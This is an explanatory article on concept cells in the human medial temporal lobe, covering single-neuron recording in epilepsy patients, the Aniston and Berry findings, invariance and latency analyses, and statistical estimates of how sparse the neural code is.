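# Concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe and their parallels in artificial neural networks

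## How are single neurons recorded in people, and what is a neural code?

Concept cells are neurons that respond to one person, place or object across very different pictures of it and, in the strict sense of the term, to its name as well. They lie in the human medial temporal lobe (MTL), a region deep in each side of the brain that people need to form conscious memories. Neuroscientists first described them in 2005. Nearly all the evidence comes from people with severe epilepsy, since hardly anyone else has electrodes in that region fine enough to pick up a single neuron. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have since found units that seem to behave similarly, and they disagree about how close the parallel is. Arguments on both subjects tend to depend on what an electrode can detect and what it means for a neuron to "code for" something.

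### From electrode to neuron

Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Surgery may help some of them if the surgeon knows which tissue starts the seizures. Scalp recordings and brain scans may show this. When they don't, surgeons implant electrodes inside the brain, and the patient stays in the hospital for a few days to a couple of weeks while doctors wait for seizures. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers use this time to record single neurons.

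For a deep target such as the MTL, surgeons use a depth electrode, a thin hollow rod with metal contacts along its length. The contacts register the summed activity of many neurons, which is what the doctors need. To record individual neurons, the team threads a bundle of much finer wires through the rod until they stick out 3 to 5 mm past the tip. In *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, a study from Bonn, the rod is 1.25 mm across, and the bundle holds eight insulated recording wires and one bare reference wire, each 40 micrometres thick. Researchers in Los Angeles began recording with microwires in the early 1970s. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, first author of the 2005 paper on concept cells, notes with some regret in *Plugging in to Human Memory* (2019) that the design has barely changed since. Surgeons also place fine electrodes when they fit brain stimulators for Parkinson's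 disease or brain–computer interfaces for paralysed people (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021, *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*), but those procedures do not normally target the MTL.

Neurons signal by firing spikes, voltage pulses that last about a millisecond. A wire usually picks up spikes from several nearby neurons at once, along with background noise from more distant ones. The recording system samples the voltage about 30,000 times a second. Software then keeps only the fast-changing part of the signal, marks each moment when the voltage crosses a threshold, describes the shape of each pulse by a few numbers, and groups pulses of similar shape. This grouping, called spike sorting, works because a neuron's position relative to the wire gives its spikes a characteristic shape.

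Researchers label a group of spikes a single unit if it looks clean enough to come from one neuron, and a multi-unit if it seems to mix a few neurons that they cannot tell apart. A neuron needs a short time to recover after each spike, so a group with many spikes less than 3 milliseconds apart probably mixes neurons. A person often makes the final decision. In *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie*, Darcher, Gerken and colleagues (2026) had an experienced rater review every group in recordings from 29 patients who watched a full feature film. This yielded 1,190 single units and 1,096 multi-units, about 79 units per patient and two for each wire that picked up anything. The "2,286 neurons" in the paper's full title include both kinds, a common shorthand in this field.

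Sorting spikes can uncover a response that is invisible in the unsorted signal. Rey and colleagues give an example from one wire in a patient's left hippocampus, which recorded 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. Sorting split them into five groups. The smallest group they discuss held 1% of the spikes, fewer than 200, and came from a neuron that fired for a picture of the Taj Mahal and stayed nearly silent for everything else.

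Spike sorting also often makes errors. Niediek, Boström and colleagues (2016), in *Reliable Analysis of Single-Unit Recordings from the Human Brain under Noisy Conditions*, tested their own program on simulated recordings, where the correct answer is known. It recovered 71.5% of the simulated neurons, while experts manually using an older program had recovered 66.7%. On real recordings from six patients, each method missed about a fifth of the convincing responses that the other found. Neurons that rarely fire are the easiest to miss, and when a sorter merges two neurons, the result looks less selective than either. Many of these errors therefore probably hide selectivity rather than create it.

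Many wires pick up no spikes. Some break, and others end up in fluid or white matter instead of among cell bodies. Rey and colleagues found spikes on 37% of 441 channels. *Microelectrode Implantation in Human Insula*, which covers a different region, reports its failures more openly than most papers. Electrical interference ruined the data from the first seven patients, and after the team improved the shielding, it found spikes on 13 of 64 channels.

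A typical experiment lasts about half an hour. Following one neuron for longer is difficult because the wires shift, as can happen during a seizure, and the electrical noise on a hospital ward keeps changing. Niediek and colleagues recorded eight patients overnight and could follow some responsive units for more than 12 hours. But in one patient, one unit responded to a picture in the evening and a different unit responded to it in the morning, and the researchers could not tell whether they had recorded one neuron or two.

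### The medial temporal lobe

The MTL consists of the hippocampus, amygdala, entorhinal cortex and parahippocampal cortex, along with some smaller neighbouring areas. It receives visual information late. Neurons in the first visual area of the cortex, at the back of the head, respond to simple features such as an edge at a certain angle. Neurons further along the pathway respond to more complex shapes, and some in the inferior temporal cortex, the last purely visual stage in monkeys, respond to faces. The inferior temporal cortex connects directly to the MTL, but its neurons respond about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears, whereas human MTL neurons take about 300 on average. Rey and colleagues suggest that the brain uses this gap for further processing that turns a sight into something more like a meaning.

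Damage to the MTL harms memory far more than sight. The classic case is H.M., whom William Scoville and Brenda Milner described in 1957. A surgeon had removed much of his MTL on both sides to treat his epilepsy, and afterward he could hardly form new memories of facts or events. Kubska and Kamiński describe other patients with MTL damage who likewise keep old memories but struggle to form new ones. Most researchers therefore treat MTL neurons as part of a memory system, even when the experiment consists of showing pictures.

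### Finding the right picture

A neuron that responds to only one person stays nearly silent unless the patient is shown that person. Even with a wire next to the neuron, researchers might therefore never learn what it responds to. To find out, they run a screening session, often in the morning. The patient sits in front of a laptop and sees about 100 pictures in shuffled order, each shown six times for one second at a time. After each picture, the patient presses a key to report whether it showed a person, a task that mainly keeps their attention on the screen. The session takes about half an hour.

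The team talks to the patient about their life and interests, then chooses many of the pictures to match, such as photos of relatives, favourite actors and places they know. Quian Quiroga describes a neuron that fired to equations in a patient interested in mathematics, and another that fired to Mr. T's character from *Rocky III* in a fan of the film. With a standard set of pictures, the researchers would probably have missed both responses.

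Within hours, the researchers analyse the data and build further sessions around the pictures that neurons responded to. They may show other photographs of the same person, the person's name, or the same picture many more times. Rey and colleagues took 10 to 25 pictures from each screening and showed each one 25 to 35 times. What seemed to be the same neuron responded to the Taj Mahal again five hours later. Other researchers use the pictures in a memory task. For *Dataset of human-single neuron activity during a Sternberg working memory task*, researchers screened 21 patients and then asked them to hold in mind one to three of the pictures that had drawn selective responses.

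Researchers also have to decide what counts as a response. Rey and colleagues looked at the period from 200 to 600 milliseconds after a picture appeared. They required, among other things, a typical spike count more than four standard deviations above the unit's baseline and a rise that was consistent from trial to trial. Niediek and colleagues used a different statistical test, then showed the 2,672 candidate responses it found to five human raters. For about 60% of the candidates, most of the raters saw no convincing response. The number of pictures a neuron is reported to respond to therefore depends partly on the criteria the researchers chose.

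### What the method misses

Doctors alone decide where the electrodes go. The MTL gets good coverage because seizures often start there, but other regions that matter for memory may get none. Even within the hippocampus, researchers cannot tell which subregion a wire has reached, because the wires are too fine to locate one by one on a scan. Darcher and colleagues give all the wires in a bundle the same coordinates.

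Quian Quiroga thinks it very unlikely that epilepsy or the drugs used to treat it produce these selective responses. Similar responses appear both near the seizure source and far from it, including on the other side of the brain, and in patients with different kinds of epilepsy. Epilepsy should also make neurons more excitable and therefore less selective, which is the opposite of what researchers find. Patients take different drugs, and doctors reduce the doses during the hospital stay to bring on seizures, without any clear change in the results. Some teams also choose their patients as a precaution. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, none of the 21 patients had a seizure source in the hippocampus. These are good reasons to believe that the selectivity is real, but they give less support to exact figures, such as the percentage of neurons that respond,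 because nobody has the same recordings from healthy people to compare.

Small samples are a harder problem. Most hospitals implant electrodes in only a few such patients a year, and a session yields perhaps 80 units out of roughly a billion neurons in the MTL. Researchers rarely record two neurons at once that respond to the same thing, so they have to pool data across patients and use statistical arguments to draw conclusions about the whole population of neurons.

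The choice of pictures also biases the estimate. MTL neurons respond more often to things that matter to the patient, so pictures of relatives and favourite actors will draw more responses than a random sample of the world would. Silent neurons bias the estimate in the opposite direction. A neuron that responds to very few things will probably respond to none of 100 pictures, and if it hardly fires otherwise, spike sorting may not detect it at all. Nobody knows how large either effect is. One advantage of the fixed wires used in patients is that researchers cannot move them in search of active neurons, a practice that leads some animal researchers to pass over quiet ones.

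### Local, sparse and distributed codes

A neural code is a rule that links things in the world to patterns of firing. Someone who knew the rule could work out from the firing what a person was looking at or thinking of. A hypothetical brain with just eight neurons, each either firing or silent, can illustrate how codes differ.

In a local code, each thing has its own neuron. Eight neurons can represent eight things, with neuron 3 firing for a person's grandmother, for example, and neuron 4 for the Eiffel Tower. Such a code is easy to read, but if neuron 3 dies, the code can no longer represent the grandmother. Assigning two neurons to each thing solves this problem, but then the eight neurons can represent only four things.

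In a fully distributed code, any pattern of activity can stand for something, so eight neurons can represent 2⁸ = 256 different things. Each neuron fires for half of them. Finding neuron 3 active therefore narrows the candidates from 256 to 128, and identifying the thing requires checking all eight neurons.

Sparse codes fall between these extremes. If each thing activates exactly two of the eight neurons, the code can represent 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 things, one for each pair. Each neuron belongs to seven pairs, so finding neuron 3 active narrows the 28 candidates to seven. Finding the other active neuron then identifies the thing.

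| Code | Neurons active for each thing | Things that eight neurons can cover | Things each neuron fires for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Sparse (pairs) | 2 | 28 | 7 of 28 |
| Fully distributed | 4 on average | 256 | 128 of 256 |

On average, the share of neurons active for a thing equals the share of things that a neuron fires for. In the pair code, each thing activates 2 of the 8 neurons and each neuron fires for 7 of the 28 things, so both shares are a quarter. The two are equal because they come from counting the same filled squares in a grid of neurons against things, once by columns and once by rows. Researchers can't count all the neurons that respond to a picture, but they can estimate what share of neurons do by measuring how many pictures each recorded neuron responds to.

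The codes with more capacity become ambiguous when two things appear together and both of their patterns switch on. The local code remains unambiguous. In the pair code, activity in neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 could come from the pairs 1–2 and 3–4, 1–3 and 2–4, or 1–4 and 2–3. The fully distributed code is far more ambiguous.

Suppose a researcher has a single wire, next to neuron 3, and time to show four things picked at random. If neuron 3 fires for exactly one of them, that is only weak evidence for a local code, because the same result would occur 50% of the time under the local code, about 45% under the pair code and 25% under the fully distributed one. To tell the codes apart, the researcher needs many more pictures or many more neurons. Real neurons are harder to interpret because they can fire at many different rates.

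### The grandmother cell

The idea that each thing has its own neuron predates recordings of single neurons. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces it to William James, who wrote in 1890 of a "pontifical" cell to which consciousness is attached. In 1940 the physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected this idea in favour of "a million-fold democracy" of cells.

In 1967, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski made the first detailed proposal that some neurons represent whole faces, hands or places. He called them gnostic units. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that neurons early in the visual pathway respond to simple features and later ones respond to combinations of them, and Konorski reasoned that this progression should continue up to gnostic units. He also knew that some brain injuries destroy the ability to recognise one kind of thing and spare the rest,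 as the loss of an area full of these units would.

Around 1969, Jerry Lettvin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who did not know of Konorski's book, told his students a joke about a surgeon who finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, in whatever form she appears. The surgeon removes them all from Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel, who is troubled by his mother. Portnoy wakes up remembering a red dress that used to walk around the house, but not who wore it. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. People later used that name for the idea that exactly one neuron represents each thing, although Lettvin's story has thousands of neurons for one mother.

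Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, argues that the term "grandmother cell" never had a settled meaning. It is unclear whether such a cell would respond to one's own grandmother or to grandmothers in general, and whether it would respond only to the sight of her or also to her voice. Barwich also objects to treating grandmother cells and gnostic units as the same idea, because different mechanisms can produce a highly selective response.

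Horace Barlow took a position between James and Sherrington in his 1972 paper, which proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He thought a single cell could not represent everything in a percept, and suggested that a small number of cells do it together, in a sparse code. He called them cardinal cells, since cardinals rank below the pope and there are more of them.

The early evidence from monkeys did not favour the strict version. Gross's laboratory had found neurons in the inferior temporal cortex that fired selectively to faces and hands, and some people took these for grandmother cells. But even the most selective face cells usually fired, more weakly, to several different faces. By the time Gross wrote his history, textbooks mostly mentioned the grandmother cell to contrast it with distributed codes. The argument restarted in 2005 with the report of a human neuron that fired to pictures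 of the actress Jennifer Aniston. *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, which the researchers wrote for general readers in Scientific American, rejects the most extreme reading, that only one neuron represents her, because if a handful of wires could hit one such neuron, there must be many more.

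## What did the recordings of concept cells find?

The 2005 paper built on earlier experiments in which patients looked at pictures from broad categories. Kreiman, Koch and Fried (2000), in *Category-specific visual responses of single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe*, found that 14% of 427 neurons responded selectively to categories such as faces, animals, famous people, or natural scenes and houses. They could predict a picture's category from a neuron's firing rate with an average error rate of 24%.

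Some units were much more selective than neurons that fire for animals in general, which are not concept cells. The doctoral thesis *On the neuronal activity in the human brain during visual recognition* (Kreiman, 2002) describes units that responded to only one or a few pictures. In their earlier recordings, the researchers had also noticed a unit that fired only to three completely different pictures of Bill Clinton. Others fired only to the Beatles, to cartoons from *The Simpsons* or to the basketball player Michael Jordan. The team then designed an experiment to search for such units systematically.

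### The 2005 experiment

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight patients over 21 sessions. They showed about 94 pictures in a morning screening session, then found three to eight pictures of each person or thing that neurons had responded to, varying the clothing, size and viewpoint as much as they could. In the testing session later that day, they showed about 89 pictures. Most were of roughly 14 people or things, each seen in several views, and the rest were single pictures of other faces, houses and animals. In 18 of the 21 sessions, the patients also saw written names.

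The recordings yielded 993 units: 343 single units and 650 multi-units. With 89 pictures for each unit, random firing had about 88,000 chances to look like a response, so the threshold had to be strict. For each picture, the researchers counted the spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after it appeared and took the median across its six showings. For the baseline, they averaged the spike counts in an equally long period before the pictures appeared. They counted a response only if the median was at least two spikes and more than five standard deviations above the baseline average.

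The two-spike minimum matters for neurons that hardly ever fire. The Jennifer Aniston unit had an average baseline of 0.02 spikes, and five standard deviations above that was only 0.82, so without the minimum, a median of one spike would have counted as a response. Because the criterion uses the median, a burst during a single showing isn't enough. At least three of the six showings must each produce two or more spikes.

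By this standard, 132 units (13%) responded to at least one picture. On average, each of these units responded to 2.8% of the pictures it was tested with, or two or three out of 89. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* found a similar share of responsive units in a larger sample, 785 of 4,917 (16%), using a comparable set of 100 pictures.

### Testing for invariance

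A neuron that responds to one photograph of an actress could be responding to her smile or her dress rather than to who she is. So whenever a unit responded to a picture, Quian Quiroga and colleagues checked where other pictures of the same person or thing ranked among its responses. They used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, a standard way to measure how well a signal separates two groups.

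Suppose a unit's median spike counts are 5 and 2 for two pictures of a person, and 3, 1, 0 and 0 for four other pictures. The researcher starts with a cutoff above 5 and lowers it step by step. At each step, the hit rate is the share of the person's pictures that reach the cutoff, and the false positive rate is the share of the other pictures that do.

- At a cutoff of 5, the hit rate is 1/2 and the false positive rate is 0.
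- At 3, the hit rate is still 1/2 and the false positive rate is 1/4.
- At 2, the hit rate is 1 and the false positive rate is still 1/4.
- Below that, only the false positive rate rises, until it also reaches 1.

The area under the curve of hit rate against false positive rate is 0.875 here. This equals the share of pairings, seven out of eight, in which the person's picture drew more spikes than the other picture. A unit whose firing is unrelated to the person would score about 0.5. The Aniston unit scored 1.00 because each of the seven pictures of her alone drew more spikes than any of the other 80 pictures in the session.

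A high score could still be luck, especially with few pictures. The researchers therefore drew 99 random sets of pictures, each the same size as the real set, and calculated the area for each one. They called a unit invariant only if the real set had a larger area than all 99. If the unit's response didn't depend on who was in the picture, the real set would have the largest area about once in 100 tries.

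At that rate, one or two of the 132 responsive units would pass by chance, but 51 passed. The comparison slightly favours the real set, because the researchers ran the test only when at least one picture in that set had already drawn a response. But chance passes would have to be nearly 40 times as common as expected to account for all 51. Two other analyses gave similar totals of 55 and 49.

Of the 51 units, 38 preferred a particular person, six a landmark, five a kind of animal and two a food. The units classed as "invariant" varied in how consistently they favored their preferred subject. The areas ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94. At 0.76, the unit responds more strongly to the other picture in roughly a quarter of the pairings. The test also ranks pictures without requiring each one to cross the response threshold, so a unit can pass with a strong but imperfect preference.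 The researchers acknowledge this by defining invariance as firing "mainly, albeit not necessarily uniquely" to one person or thing.

Far fewer units, only eight, responded selectively to a person or thing and to its written name, but to no other name.

| Region | Responsive units | Invariant across pictures | Also responded to the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 60 | 27 (45%) | 6 |
| Parahippocampal cortex | 20 | 11 (55%) | 0 |
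| Amygdala | 30 | 8 (27%) | 1 |
| Entorhinal cortex | 22 | 5 (23%) | 1 |
| Total | 132 | 51 (39%) | 8 |

### Aniston, Berry and the Opera House

The Aniston unit was in the left posterior hippocampus. It fired almost five spikes on average between 300 and 600 milliseconds after a picture of Jennifer Aniston appeared, and it stayed nearly silent for most other pictures. It did not respond to pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt, although a simple detector of her face should have. Kubska and Kamiński note that it did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*, so the unit may have represented something wider than one woman, such as the show or its cast. But the seven photographs alone don't show whether the unit responded to meaning or appearance, because even varied pictures of one person share her features.

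The evidence from the Halle Berry unit is stronger. This single unit, in another patient's right anterior hippocampus, fired to photographs of the actress, a drawing of her and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a role she had recently played. It did not fire to other drawings or to pictures of Catwoman that did not show Berry, which rules out the costume as the trigger. It also fired to the letters "Halle Berry", which look nothing like a face, so the link between the letters and the photographs must come from what the patient knew.

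The patient may have pictured her face on reading the name, and Kreiman's thesis reports neurons that respond during visual imagery. But the patient would still have needed to know whose name it was to picture the right face.

The third example is a multi-unit in the left anterior hippocampus. It responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House and of the Baha'i Temple, which the patient also identified as the Opera House. The firing matched what the patient believed the building to be, but the patient presumably confused the buildings because they look alike, and a neuron tuned to their shape would also respond to both. The researchers treated the two buildings as one landmark in the ROC test, so the area of 0.97 isn't evidence that belief mattered more than shape.

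The better evidence is that the multi-unit also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" but not to "Eiffel Tower". Even so, one neuron in the multi-unit may have responded to the buildings and another to the words.

Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two people, or to a person and an object. Six of these were multi-units, which might have combined two neurons that each responded to one person or object, but two were single units.

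Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave this as one reason for not claiming that each concept has its own neuron. They also noted that a half-hour session covers only a tiny part of what someone knows, so a unit that responds to one person in the session may respond to many things that weren't shown. And if each neuron responded to only one thing, the researchers would have been very unlikely to find that thing with about 90 pictures. They still thought the MTL's code was far from fully distributed, and described it as "sparse, explicit and invariant", where explicit means that a very small number of neurons would be enough to tell who is in the picture.

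### Spoken names

If these neurons represent a person rather than the person's appearance, they should also respond to the sound of the person's name. In *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, Quian Quiroga, Kraskov, Koch and Fried (2009) presented pictures of people, their written names, and their names spoken by a computer voice. Some neurons responded to all three. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a passage describing a neuron in the left anterior hippocampus that fired to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken names. It also fired more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. A neuron in the entorhinal cortex responded in the same way to Saddam Hussein, and to nobody else in the session.

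The researchers also used pictures and names of themselves. National Geographic's *The Legend of Grandmother Cells Continues* reports that some neurons responded to individual members of the team, whom the patients had met only a day or two before. These responses must have formed in that time, roughly as fast as people learn who a new acquaintance is, rather than over years of seeing someone on television.

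The 2009 study also found that responses across pictures, text and sound became more common further along the pathway through the MTL. This may explain why, in the 2005 study, the parahippocampal cortex, an early stage of the pathway, had the highest share of units invariant across pictures but none that responded to names. However, only 20 units there were responsive, so the lack of responses to names could easily be due to chance.

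### Why the delay matters

Response times also follow the order of the stages. Mormann, Kornblith and colleagues (2008), in *Latency and Selectivity of Single Neurons Indicate Hierarchical Processing*, combined 96 sessions from 35 patients and found 398 selective units among 3,278. Parahippocampal units responded earliest and were the least selective, and units that responded later tended to be more selective. This relationship also held within the parahippocampal cortex, the entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus, but not within the amygdala.

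Mormann and colleagues concluded that the MTL builds increasingly specific representations in stages. The 2005 study found no clear timing differences between regions, but it had only a third as many responsive units. The correlation between later firing and greater selectivity is consistent with a chain of stages, but it does not prove that the late neurons get their selectivity from the early ones. The late, selective units also tended to have low baseline firing rates, so they may differ from the early ones in cell type as well as in position in the chain.

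Even the early responses are slower than those recorded in monkeys. Rey, Fried and Quian Quiroga (2014), in *Timing of Single-Neuron and Local Field Potential Responses*, measured an average onset of 260 milliseconds in five patients. In monkeys doing recognition memory tasks, neurons in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex respond after 100 to 200 milliseconds. Human concept cells should be about as fast as these neurons if they simply relayed what the visual cortex had identified.

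The delay suggests that these cells are not responsible for recognising faces, because the visual system has probably finished most of that process before they fire. This is consistent with the effects of MTL damage, which impairs memory far more than sight. Mormann (2025), in *Single-neuron correlates of perception and memory in the human medial temporal lobe*, also describes the delay as far longer than object recognition requires, and counts it among the reasons to think that the cells supply material for memories.

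Some visual signal reaches the MTL sooner. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, measured high-gamma power, an electrical signal that reflects the average firing of many nearby neurons. In the hippocampus it began to rise about 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared, only about 10 milliseconds later than in a visual area that feeds into the region. The patients and the task were different, so the comparison is rough. But if it holds, slow delivery from the visual cortex can't explain the whole delay, and some other process takes perhaps another 100 milliseconds before concept cells fire.

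Rey, Fried and Quian Quiroga showed patients pictures very briefly, so that they recognised some and missed others. For most of the pictures a patient recognised, whatever they showed, a slow electrical wave appeared across most of the MTL 50 to 100 milliseconds before the selective neurons fired. The wave did not appear for pictures the patient missed. The researchers propose that it opens a brief window in which signals from different senses can combine.

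They also said the neurons fired only when the patient consciously recognised the picture, but later evidence contradicts this. Reber, Faber and colleagues (2017) found in *Single-Neuron Correlates of Conscious Perception in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* that neurons also responded to their preferred pictures when patients did not consciously see them, although these responses were weaker, later and more spread out in time.

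### Concepts or pictures?

In the 2005 study, only the eight units that responded to names could count as concept cells in the strict sense. They made up 6% of the responsive units and at most 16% of the 51 units that passed the invariance test.

The true share is probably higher, because three sessions included no names. In the published examples, the name appeared as only one or two items in a session, compared with three to eight pictures, so a unit had fewer chances to cross the threshold for the name. A 2026 study of sleep found that 86 of 314 selective units responded to names, which is still a minority (27%).

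Visual features might also explain the responses of the remaining units. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus*, argue that such features help determine which faces these neurons respond to. They use an artificial image-recognition network to turn each picture into a list of visual features, which gives it a position in a space where similar pictures lie close together. In their account, a neuron responds to any picture that falls within its own region of this space. Photographs of one actress may well cluster in such a region. A neuron tuned to that region would respond to nearly all of them and to few other pictures, so it could pass the ROC test without representing who she is.

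Visual features can't explain why the same neuron responds to a photograph, a string of letters and a synthetic voice. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, the smell of banana and the written word, which visual features can't explain either. "Concept" seems a fair description for units like these, though the concept may be broader than the label researchers give it. A unit that has responded only to photographs could be responding to visual features or to a concept, so calling it a concept cell is a guess until someone tests it with a name or another sense.

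## How few neurons respond to each concept?

The sparseness of a code is the share of things that activate a neuron, which on average is also the share of neurons that each thing activates. Confusingly, a lower number means a sparser code.

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) estimated sparseness from the first recordings of concept cells and some additional sessions. They treated each neuron as either responding to a picture or not. They also assumed that neurons respond independently and all have the same sparseness, *a*.

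### Estimating sparseness from one neuron

Suppose a neuron responds to *s* out of *S* pictures. Each response has probability *a* and each failure to respond has probability 1 − *a*, so the probability of the whole result is proportional to *a*ˢ(1 − *a*)ˢ′, where *s*′ = *S* − *s* is the number of failures. Before seeing any data, Waydo and colleagues took every value of *a* between 0 and 1 to be equally likely, an assumption known as a flat prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data. Since the prior is flat, the updated distribution, or posterior, has the same shape as that probability:

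p(*a* | *s*) ∝ *a*ˢ(1 − *a*)ˢ′

The posterior peaks at *s*/*S*, the share of pictures that drew a response. Its mean is (*s* + 1)/(*S* + 2), which is the share we would get if the neuron had been tested on two more pictures and responded to one of them. The mean follows from the area under *a*ᵐ(1 − *a*)ⁿ between 0 and 1, which is m!n!/(m + n + 1)!. With n = *S* − *s*, the mean is the area for m = *s* + 1 divided by the area for m = *s*.

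| Responses to 100 pictures | Most likely sparseness | Mean of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1/102 = 1.0% |
| 1 | 1% | 2/102 = 2.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 11/102 = 10.8% |

The first row shows how little we can learn from one quiet neuron. A neuron that responds to 1% of all things has a 37% chance of not responding to any of 100 random pictures, so a lack of responses doesn't rule out a sparseness of 1%. But if two neurons with the same sparseness both fail to respond to the same 100 pictures, there are 200 failures, and the mean drops to 1/202, or 0.5%. With dozens of quiet neurons, it can fall far lower. The estimate therefore has to combine neurons, including the ones that never respond.

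### Combining the sessions

For each recording session, Waydo and colleagues counted the units that responded to at least one picture and the pictures that drew a response from at least one unit. They calculated the probability of these counts for each value of *a*, then applied Bayes' rule again to get one curve per session. Finally, they averaged the curves from 34 sessions, which had yielded 1,425 units from 11 patients.

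The answer depends on how strong a response must be to count. With a threshold of five standard deviations above baseline, the averaged curve peaked at 0.23% and had a mean of 0.54%. With a threshold of three, it peaked at 0.70% and had a mean of 1.2%. Waydo and colleagues concluded that the sparseness most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

Waydo and colleagues calculated that, at 0.54%, a typical picture would activate about 5 million of the roughly one billion neurons in the MTL. At 0.23%, it would activate a bit more than 2 million. Both estimates depend on the recorded units being typical of the whole region. Rey and colleagues cite Waydo and colleagues' paper for a figure of less than a million, but the paper's calculation doesn't go that low.

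By one estimate, an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 distinct objects. Multiplying this by 0.54% suggests that each neuron responds to about 50 to 150 of them. The calculation also assumes that the pictures are a fair sample of everything the patient recognises, and that the neurons' function is to represent such things.

### Where the single figure fails

An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. If every unit had a sparseness of 0.54%, the chance that a given unit would respond to at least one picture would be 1 − 0.9946⁸⁸, or 38%. That predicts 15.9 responsive units per session, but Waydo and colleagues observed only 7.9.

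The number of pictures that drew a response was much closer to the prediction, at 16.4 compared with 17.9. Since only about half the expected number of units responded, each must have responded to more pictures on average than the model predicts. The observed averages imply at least 2.1 pictures per responsive unit, compared with the predicted 1.3.

The sparseness *a* must be about 0.24% to match the number of responsive units but about 0.49% to match the number of pictures, so no single value fits both.

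Waydo and colleagues nevertheless judged that the model agreed "very well" with the data. They pointed out that sessions differed in their numbers of units and pictures, so a calculation based on an average session can't match exactly. But this variation can't explain a twofold gap, because even if every session had used just 57 pictures, the fewest in any session, the model would predict about 11 responsive units. More likely, the assumption of equal sparseness is wrong.

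### Two groups of neurons

In *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, Magyar and Collins (2014) dropped that assumption. They borrowed statistical methods from particle physics, where researchers also count rare events in very many trials. They used data from Mormann and colleagues (2008), which include the number of units in each part of the MTL that responded to no pictures, one picture, two pictures and so on, out of an average of 97 pictures.

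They tried three models. In one, all units have the same sparseness. Another adds a group of units that never respond. The last has two groups that both respond, but at different rates, so the probability that a unit responds to exactly *k* of the *S* pictures is a weighted sum of two binomial distributions:

P(*k*) = *f* · Binomial(*k*; *S*, *a*₁) + (1 − *f*) · Binomial(*k*; *S*, *a*₂)

Here *f* is the share of units in the first group, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two sparseness values. Magyar and Collins searched for the values that made the observed counts most probable. In the hippocampus, they found that 7% of units respond to 2.6% of pictures, and the other 93% respond to only 0.1%. (The paper's detailed results put the smaller group at 6%.)

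The table compares the observed counts for 1,194 hippocampal units with the counts that follow from these rounded values and from the best single value, 0.26%.

| Pictures that drew a response | Observed units | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,014 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 115 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 26 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 18 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0.2 | 21 |

The single-group model predicts twice as many units with one response as were observed, and almost none with four or more. Magyar and Collins measured the misfit with chi-squared, which adds up the squared gaps between observed and predicted counts, each divided by the predicted count. Chance alone should give a value of a few. For the hippocampal data, chi-squared was about 510 for the single-group model, 20 for the model with a silent group and 2.3 for the model with two active groups.

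The smaller group produces about two thirds of all responses, although it has only 7% of the units. Multiplying each group's size by its sparseness gives 0.07 × 2.6% = 0.182% for the smaller group and 0.93 × 0.1% = 0.093% for the larger one. In a session with 97 pictures, about 92% of the smaller group's units would respond to at least one, compared with 9% of the larger group's. Researchers who study only the responsive units therefore get a very unrepresentative sample of the hippocampus.

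The earlier estimate of 50 to 150 things per neuron is therefore an average that describes hardly any actual neuron. If people recognise 10,000 to 30,000 things, a neuron in the smaller group would respond to 260 to 780 of them and a neuron in the larger group to 10 to 30. Most units that responded to exactly one picture, and so looked like concept cells, would belong to the larger group.

The model also fits the entorhinal cortex well, with 5% of units responding to 3.2% of pictures and the rest to about 0.05%. It fits the amygdala less well. It fits poorly in the parahippocampal cortex, where 15 of 293 units responded to six or more pictures, including one that responded to 12.

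The data show that units differ enormously in how often they respond and that most respond very rarely, but a good fit doesn't prove that the hippocampus contains two types of neuron. Magyar and Collins note that several groups with similar sparseness would look almost the same as one, so the real values may spread over a range. They also suggest that a neuron's group could depend on the stimuli. A neuron that rarely responds to famous people might respond to many tunes, so it would belong to the smaller group instead of the larger one if the experiment used music.

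The 0.1% figure is also less certain than the 2.6% figure. It comes almost entirely from units that responded once, and false alarms also usually appear as single responses. Random firing that crossed the threshold for one picture in 1,000 would produce much the same pattern. Magyar and Collins acknowledge that their method requires false alarms to be much rarer than real responses, but the response counts alone can't show whether they are.

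### What pushes the estimate up or down

Several features of the recordings bias the estimate, and not all in the same direction.

| Source of bias | Effect on the estimate | Possible size |
|---|---|---|
| Many pictures show things that matter to the patient | Too high | Unknown |
| Recordings miss neurons that stay silent | Too high | Perhaps tenfold |
| Some units contain several neurons | Too high | 0.1% falls to 0.06% for the larger hippocampal group |
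| Some neurons may not represent things at all | Too low | 0.54% rises to 0.9% without half of the unresponsive units |
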